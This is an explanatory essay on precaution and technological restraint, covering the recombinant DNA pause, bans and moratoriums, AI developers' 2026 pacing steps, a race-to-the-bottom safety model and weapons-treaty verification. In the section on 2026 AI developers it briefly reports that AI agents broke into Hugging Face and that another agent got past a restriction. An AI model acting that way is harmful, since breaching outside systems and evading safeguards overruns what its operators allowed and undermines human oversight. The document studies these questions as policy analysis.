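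Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, assume that nature is kind, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A father who drives his daughter to school because he fears strangers may forget about traffic accidents.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a rule about who must provide the evidence. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to research the dangers, and if the company fails to show this, the rule gives a clear answer. This fairly answers the complaint that the principle gives no guidance. It does not show that the rule's answer will be the safer one, because patients can still die while a drug company collects its evidence.

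### Limiting precaution to catastrophe

Other defenders avoid Sunstein's objection by reserving the principle for catastrophes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that such versions have become more common and trace one to an influential paper by Gardiner. His rule, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, is to choose the option whose worst realistic outcome is the least bad. It applies only if people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options.

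A hiker in fog has to choose between a narrow ledge and a longer road. The ledge would save her only half an hour, and she cannot tell how likely she is to fall from it, but a fall would kill her. Under Gardiner's rule, she should take the road. The rule compares the dangers of the options, whereas Sunstein's strong principle forbids every option that has one and so gives her no answer.

But many inventions offer much more than a saved half-hour. More could deny that Gardiner's rule applies to a cure for a common disease, because the patients care a great deal about the gain. *There is no core to precaution* objects instead that no single formula can capture precaution, and it uses examples from navigation to show how varied precautionary practices are.

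Taleb and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to harm that is irreversible and can spread through the whole system. For anything else, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They reason that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They add that evidence of ruin always comes too late, so doubts about the science are a reason for more caution.

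Taleb and colleagues apply this rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects stay limited in area, so they allow nuclear power in small amounts. They want severe limits on modified crops because the crops can breed with wild plants and spread, and because maize products are in a great many foods.

A one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite harm has the same expected harm as a one-in-two chance, so the rule cannot distinguish between them. If holding back also carries some tiny chance of extinction, both options are infinitely bad and Sunstein's paralysis returns. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some natural risks as practically zero, arguing that the Earth has survived them for billions of years. But somebody has to estimate a risk to decide that it is small enough to ignore, and treating the harm as infinite was supposed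 to make such estimates unnecessary.

Their case against modified crops is also weaker than their general argument. A new gene that spreads could do great damage without coming close to ending humanity. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues think it is enough to show that a harm would spread, even if nobody can say what it would be. Showing this makes ruin easier to imagine but not much more likely. But they are right that years of safe harvests would prove little about a small risk, just as 24 safe flights proved little about the space shuttle.

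### The proactionary principle

More's alternative grew out of a 2004 Extropy Institute meeting on the faults of the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the value of freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. Decision makers must count the benefits lost to a restriction as fully as the harm from an invention. They must treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They may consider a restriction only if the harm is both significantly likely and severe. They must keep any restriction in proportion to the danger and revisit the decision later.

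According to the document, people would have had no electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water if they had widely applied the precautionary principle. This is a fair objection to the strong version of the principle, which would have given opponents of these inventions an easy case. The objection is much weaker against the ruin rule, because although X-rays injured patients and doctors, the injuries could not spread, and other people learned from them.

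More's principle gives irreversible harm priority over temporary harm, but it also puts immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. These priorities conflict when the threat is a small chance of extinction next century, because extinction would be irreversible but the threat is distant and uncertain.

According to the document, decision makers should prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which could be enough to justify restraint because extinction is such a large loss. However, they might never compare expected values, because they are allowed to restrict something only if it is significantly likely to cause harm. The principle does not define "significantly", so an enthusiast and a worrier could both claim to be following it.

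### One invention under four rules

Suppose a disease kills half a million people a year and an ordinary cure will arrive in 20 years. A laboratory engineers a harmless virus that spreads from person to person and makes everyone immune to the disease. Nobody can recall the virus after its release. The scientists guess that it has a one in 10,000 chance of mutating and killing everybody. Ten years of testing would reduce that chance to one in 100,000, but 5 million people would die of the disease in the meantime.

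To work out the expected value, someone has to decide whose lives count. The table gives results for the 8 billion people now alive, and for those people plus 100 billion who might live later.

| | Release now | Test, then release | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved from the disease | 10 million | 5 million | 0 |
| Expected deaths, living people | 800,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Expected deaths, including future people | 10.8 million | 1.08 million | 0 |
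| Net lives saved, living people | 9.2 million | 4.92 million | 0 |
| Net lives saved, including future people | −0.8 million | 3.92 million | 0 |

The laboratory should release the virus now if only living people count, but should test it first if future people count equally. In the second case, releasing it now would be worse than never releasing it. The choice depends on a guess about the odds and a moral judgement about future people, and experts on viruses have no special authority on that moral judgement.

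Someone who chooses by the worst case would never release the virus. The worst outcome of releasing it is extinction, whether or not it is tested first, while the worst outcome of withholding it is 10 million deaths. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two possible reasons for choosing this way. She may distrust the figure of one in 10,000 and assume that the real odds are bad, or she may accept the figure but care more about the worst outcomes. If the disease might also mutate and kill everyone, releasing and withholding the virus would have equally bad worst cases, and her rule would not help her choose between them.

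The ruin rule also forbids release, because the virus spreads everywhere and nobody can undo the damage. It allows research that cannot leak. But even after ten years of tests, a one in 100,000 chance of extinction would probably be too high for Taleb and colleagues, who ask for near-certainty that the virus is safe.

The proactionary principle points towards release, because the disease is already killing people, the mutation is hypothetical, and the opponents have to prove their case. But if a one in 10,000 chance of extinction counts as significant, the principle allows a restriction, and testing first might be a proportionate one. The requirement to review the decision later would be little use once the virus was out.

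The rules give different answers mainly because the risk is small. If the chance of a fatal mutation were 1 percent, the expected deaths among living people alone would be 80 million, and all four rules would support keeping the virus in the laboratory. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected-value rule would favour immediate release even when future people are counted, while the worst-case and ruin rules would still forbid it. Small probabilities are also the hardest to estimate, so people are most likely to disagree about which rule to use when they know little about the risk.

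A safer design could remove much of the disagreement. Suppose the laboratory could also make an injected vaccine that cannot spread and would save 6 million people. The worst-case chooser would prefer the injection to doing nothing, and the ruin rule would allow it. The injection would also have the highest expected value if future people count, since 6 million is more than the 3.92 million from testing the virus first. Those most likely to still support the spreading virus would be people who count only the living, or who think a one in 10,000 chance of extinction is too small to matter.

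## How inventions have been held back

People who decide that an invention is too dangerous to rush must still choose how to hold it back. The methods differ mainly in what they stop and how the restriction comes to an end.

### Six instruments

| Instrument | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | A line of research or a whole technology | Nothing, unless people change their minds |
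| Moratorium | Named activities, for the time being | A date or a stated condition |
| Condition-based threshold | Any step past a marked point | Passing a test |
| Waiting period | One use of something already made | The calendar |
| Funding ban | Work that needs the funder's money | The funder's decision, or money from elsewhere |
| Protective technology first | Dangerous work whose defence is missing | A working defence |

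A moratorium with a set end date expires unless someone extends it, whereas one that ends on a condition lasts until the condition is met. In January 2012, for example, leading influenza researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments for 60 days. They then had to extend the pause, which lasted about a year.

A condition-based threshold lets developers work up to a set point and go beyond it only if they pass a test. Similarly, a swimming pool might let any child into the shallow end but require her to swim a length before she uses the deep end. Such a threshold sacrifices little while the technology is harmless. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the point, design the test and judge the result.

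A waiting period requires no such judgement. Some American states make gun shops wait several days before handing over a gun, and anyone can count the days to check whether a shop has complied. But the wait ends even if nobody has used the time to learn anything.

A funding ban takes away money but leaves the work legal, so it can stop only researchers who have no other way to pay for it.

Developing protective technology first changes the order of inventions, as when a family puts up a fence before filling a swimming pool. This works only if people can build the defence without also building the dangerous technology, and Joy doubted that they could.

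### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, described one such project to a summer school in Sicily in 1971. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people then argued until around midnight about what might go wrong. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying foreign genes could escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

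Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group at MIT, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. On 26 July they published an open letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They also called for an international conference, so the pause had a likely end from the start.

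According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signers of the letter asked scientists to pause only two types of experiment, those that gave bacteria new resistance to drugs and those that used genes from animal viruses. Scientists could still join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, though the signers warned them not to do so lightly. Berg later objected to the word "moratorium". In an interview published as the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, he said the signers had identified many experiments that could go ahead without any risk. Their pause was still a moratorium in the ordinary sense, because the scientists temporarily stopped the work they had named.

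Everyone observed the pause in recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. However, no inspectors visited the laboratories, so the claim that everyone complied is based on the absence of known breaches.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. They decided that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The safest experiments required only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed equipment and restricted rooms. For some experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which had yet to be bred. A few experiments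 remained off limits. The participants had therefore replaced a moratorium with conditions for proceeding, including the development of a protective technology.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid. No one traced any illness to the new bacteria, and tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain survived badly in the human gut. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments were exempt. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

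The pause lasted about seven months and gave scientists time to agree on precautions. There is no evidence that it prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out much safer than some people had feared. But the signers could not have known that in 1974, and the delay was short.

Biologists could comply for reasons that may not apply to other inventors. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other, so a breach would have been hard to hide. Most depended on public grants, which funders could withdraw. They had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime, and nobody had a product to sell yet.

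The last of these advantages soon disappeared. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. Herbert Boyer, one of the method's two inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier for it that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and started again. The NIH's rules did not bind private companies, though companies generally said they followed them.

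The organisers also made agreement easier by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the alteration of human beings, although the latter already worried the public. In May 1973 the journal *Medical World News* had tried to reassure its readers that human genetic engineering meant new treatments and "No Brave New World", according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

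### Later pauses in biology and climate research

Scientists faced that question four decades later, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter an embryo. A child born from an altered embryo could pass the change on. In 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg urged their colleagues not to try making such changes. *Trust in Science* points out that the process was much like the one in the 1970s, with private discussions leading to a published letter and then to a large conference.

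In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 another group, again including Berg, proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing, lasting perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow it if it first announced its plan and gave people perhaps two years to discuss it. No treaty resulted, although dozens of countries prohibit the practice in their own laws. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

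A letter from respected scientists did not stop one determined man who worked largely in secret. But his punishment may have discouraged others, and by the end of 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. Restraint that fails once can still prevent most of what it is meant to prevent. That is enough for heritable editing, where each case harms at most a family, but not for a germ that could kill billions.

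The United States government has restrained research on dangerous viruses by withholding funding. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, and it asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The ban did not cover work paid for with private or foreign money. In December 2017 the government lifted the ban and required officials to review each risky proposal before funding it, replacing a general halt with case-by-case review, as at Asilomar. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous virus experiments.

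Disapproval has been the main restraint on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading sunlight-reflecting particles high in the atmosphere. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of only $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners effectively prevented research on it for decades. The taboo weakened in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments still meet strong opposition, and Harvard University abandoned a small one in 2024.

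Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe. AI Impacts notes that this evidence is missing partly because opponents have stopped even small experiments. A moratorium can become relinquishment without anyone deciding that it should, because it stops the research needed to meet the condition for lifting it. The biologists of 1974 avoided this by stopping only a few experiments.

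In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two forms, like a left and a right glove, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. The scientists feared it might escape the usual defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence appeared that it would be safe. They were proposing relinquishment that could be reversed, and they did so early, since they thought a mirror organism was at least ten years away.

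Some of the signers had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, so they were giving up their own work. In 2025 the call was still voluntary, nobody had made a mirror cell, and scientists were meeting to discuss which research to rule out. They broadly agreed not to make whole mirror organisms, but disagreed on whether to stop work on some of the parts. Mirror life may be the clearest recent case of restraint before any harm, though restraint was easy here because nobody was about to make money from it.

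### What the compiled lists show

A few well-known cases cannot show how often restraint happens, so researchers have looked for more. Maas, who wrote the essay on Joy's question for Verfassungsblog, has compiled about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. He says many of them need much more investigation.

Some of the examples in his essay are delays that nobody chose. Weavers had worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and apparently nobody had thought of it sooner. In other examples, people held back deliberately. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms in Japan for about 250 years. Teller planned a bomb of 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

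AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test. It looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Another eleven entries, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans, are plausible but uninvestigated.

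The main doubt about both lists is that people may have dropped many of these technologies because they did not work or were not worth the money, rather than out of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but a simpler explanation seems to be that the batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Teller's giant bomb would have destroyed little more than a few smaller bombs could.

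The lists sometimes differ on motives. Project Excalibur was an American attempt to shoot down missiles with lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Maas cites it as a weapon the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it separately from the resisted temptations, and the laser's test results were disappointing anyway.

Even a valuable technology may not have given any particular person or company a strong incentive to develop it. Cooling the planet, for example, would benefit almost everybody, but no company could charge them all for it. This is AI Impacts' biggest reason to doubt its own cases, since it can't tell whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

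Maas replies that people can also make the opposite mistake. When a state gives up a weapon for fear of its effects, historians may assume that the weapon could never have worked. Abandoned projects also leave fewer records than successful ones, so his list may be too short. He is right that such cases are easy to miss, but a lack of records can't show that there were more of them.

To judge whether people gave something up by holding back a technology, it helps to ask whether others later made it work and pay. Others did both with recombinant DNA, so the scientists who paused in 1974 gave something up, if only for a few months. Nuclear weapons clearly work, but many of the states that abandoned them had an ally's protection or could not easily afford a bomb, so those states may have given up less.

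If only one in ten of Maas's cases passed such checks, there would still be 16 examples of real restraint, enough to refute the claim that it never happens. But they would not show how likely restraint is to succeed next time, because nobody has a comparable list of the dangerous technologies that people went ahead with.

AI Impacts argues that restraint is easier when the people who judge a technology's safety do not profit from it. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse approval. Maas adds that people have more easily abandoned technologies that would take a long time to develop without earning money along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features.

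### The AI developers' steps of 2026

AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, so a pause would soon cost them money. In March 2023 an open letter asked them for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not agree to it, but by 2026 some of them were restraining parts of their own work.

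OpenAI imposed two moratoriums on its own work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it paused some training of its latest models for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted this run on 28 August, although The Indian Express described it in mid-September as reportedly still on hold. In September, after another agent got past a restriction, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It said that it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI both set this condition and judged whether it had met it.

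That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace across the industry. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because he feared that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He rejected a halt to training, but said that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders should check that they did.

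He proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Without evaluators, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it was keeping its promises, though evaluators do not restrain anything themselves. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised.

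Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good objection to a pause that only adds time, but a weaker one to a pause that lasts until developers meet a condition, because they could have kept studying small models until then.

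On 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he described several limits that Anthropic had placed on itself. The company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Anthropic would extend this moratorium if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. Anthropic said it had used the time to move staff to security and to fix over 18,000 security problems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

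The second measure was a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Amodei wanted a law that would make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency extend the wait.

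A waiting period of this kind slows research less than it seems to, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is usually almost as good. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The total delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to every new generation of models. Delaying pre-training has even less effect if other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would have an effect of only two or three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. Both estimates rely on a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent.

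In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was blunter about the 14 days. He compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop and not just slow down. He supposed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each wait. But a short wait could still be useful practice, as Lifland acknowledges, because a company that has learned to wait two weeks can more easily wait three months.

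Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to meet mandatory safety standards before advancing past certain levels of capability, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable danger.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each level. The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. The proposal built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes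 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

To measure capability, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *n* words, and just before each word it had given that word a probability of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Its perplexity is the *n*th root of

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ).

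If a model gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model that gave each of them one in five would score 5. Developers can calculate perplexity precisely and with little compute, but their scores are comparable only if they all use the same text and divide it up in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model will do with its abilities, and further training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI therefore has good reason to want other tests too.

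The proposal gives no figure for any limit and assigns nobody to enforce it, so it has not yet slowed anyone down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested limiting how fast AI capability could grow each year and proposed an international authority with the power to inspect the most capable projects. OpenAI now wants shared standards partly because its September pause put it at a disadvantage, but it is unclear whether rivals would comply with them.

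Some American politicians want to relinquish superintelligence. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban companies permanently from developing or deploying it. Other members of Congress had already introduced the Frontier Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Sanders-Casar ban would apply even if nobody had found such a risk.

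A permanent ban needs an especially clear definition, because no later review is scheduled to correct a bad one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". This could cover AI that already beats people at many mental tasks. If the definition instead requires a system to match people at everything, it could allow one that is very good at building its own successor but bad at an unrelated task, such as writing jokes.

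## Whether restraint survives competition

Even a well-worded ban achieves little if somebody beyond its reach continues the work. Many opponents of restraint think somebody always will, and sum this up as "what can be built will be built". They may mean that every possible invention is bound to appear eventually, that somebody will build it for the money, or that countries will build it because they fear each other.

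### What "inevitable" can mean

Bostrom has conjectured that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology allows, unless they effectively stop developing science and technology. Even if he is right, restraint may still be worthwhile, because the conjecture includes no date and a delay could protect people for decades. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody builds a dangerous machine, the chance that it happens within a century is 87 percent. Restraint that cut the yearly chance to 0.2 percent would reduce the chance over a century to 18 percent, although somebody would still almost certainly build the machine eventually.

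The economic version is more useful because it gives a reason. A company that refuses to make a profitable invention will lose customers to one that does. But governments can take away the profit. American regulators kept tightening the rules for nuclear power until new plants were no longer worth building, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed at about 20 percent since the late 1980s.

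Innovation in nuclear power did not simply move abroad after regulation. AI Impacts argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities with the right mix of money, skills and customers, and that these clusters rarely reappear elsewhere after regulation destroys them. Countries that still build nuclear plants use designs from before 1970. Copying a finished technology is much easier than inventing one, so if this argument is right, restraint works best before anyone has invented the technology. Nuclear power is a fairly easy case for restraint, though, because coal and gas also generate electricity, and a country that gave up nuclear power did not fall far behind its neighbours.

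Military rivalry does not depend on profit. A government may build a weapon it never wants to use because it fears an enemy will have it first, as Rotblat feared when he began working on the atomic bomb. Each side might prefer a world without the weapon and still build it.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how rivals who all want caution can end up abandoning it. In the paper's model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, but the model also fits other races where the winner gains far more than anyone else.

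Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *µ* is large, ability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

The teams also feel enmity, *e*, towards each other. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so it doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

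Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But the wins it would have had anyway, half the total, are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team benefits from cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

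They keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at a safety level of 0.5. Neither team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. The general formula for this case is

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The race between the two teams now has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, and each team has only a 25 percent chance of success. At full safety, there would have been no risk of disaster and each team would have had a 50 percent chance of success. Both would sign an agreement to stay at full safety, but each could then gain by secretly breaking it. Unlike the unbiased actors who go ahead alone because they misjudge a project, these teams know exactly how dangerous their work is.

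The next table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make these races more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge about the teams' abilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If everyone's ability is public and enmity is 1, the leading team can keep its safety level only as high as its lead, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Two abilities picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the winner's safety averages a third and the chance of disaster is two-thirds.

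A race can also be safer when ability matters more. If *µ* is 2 in the race between two hostile teams, the three chances of disaster in the top row fall to 0, 33 and 42 percent.

The percentages only illustrate the pattern, since nobody can measure the enmity between two companies on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also leaves out some reasons to be careful. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected that developers need some safety just to make a system work, as a racing driver needs brakes. But real teams may not know how much danger they are accepting. An overconfident team could cut its safety to 0.5 while believing it was still at 0.9.

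Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing to leave the equilibrium together. Given their result about knowledge, inspectors might make the race worse by revealing how close each team was to finishing, but could help an agreement last by revealing only how careful each team was.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, Joy's model for relinquishment, shows what can happen when nobody checks whether countries comply. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. A protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war. Countries may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, which helped to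 create the convention, could veto any action.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people in the programme and hid much of their work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected a leak but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

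To catch the programme earlier, inspectors would have needed the right to enter any laboratory or drug factory at short notice, take samples and question the staff. Even that might not have been enough. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, workers can sterilise it before the inspectors arrive, and a country that destroys its stockpile can grow another from a small frozen sample. The convention permits or forbids much of this work according to its purpose, which is hard to judge from the equipment. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

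Missiles are much easier to check. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. For 13 years each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a forbidden missile.

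Let *G* be what a country would gain by cheating, *P* what it would lose if others caught it, and *d* the chance that they would. Self-interest favours honesty if

*d* × *P* > *G*.

If cheating is worth 10 and the penalty for getting caught is 40, inspectors need to catch cheats more than a quarter of the time to deter them. The Soviet government had a low chance of being caught (*d*), because outsiders could not look inside its factories, and faced a fairly low penalty (*P*), because it could veto any punishment by the Security Council.

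Inspections also reassure honest countries. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly making such weapons too. Visits to American laboratories might have weakened that excuse for the Soviet program.

The convention has had some effect, though it worked best on countries that did not much want biological weapons. The United States gave up its weapons, and AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today.

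AI is easier to check than germs in one way, because the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could track these chips as they track uranium. But software is easy to copy, researchers can work from anywhere, and better methods could reduce the number of chips needed. Counting chips also does not show what people use them for. An agreement not to train models above a certain size would therefore be much easier to check than one not to use AI in certain kinds of research.

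Anthropic's recent steps are hard to check, even within one company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run Anthropic says it postponed, and that Anthropic itself decides which research its 14-day wait forbids. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic's October share prospectus mentioned such a delay and a false statement there would have been a legal risk. Governments have no similar document for checking a secret laboratory abroad.

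According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, Amodei listed four possible levels of international agreement: banning plainly dangerous uses, testing models together before release, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a broad slowdown or pause. He thought the last was unlikely soon because countries could not easily verify each other's compliance.

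### Pressure on the AI companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. This is weaker than saying that none of them can slow down alone, since a company or country can resist pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI went a little further in a personal comment, writing that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally".

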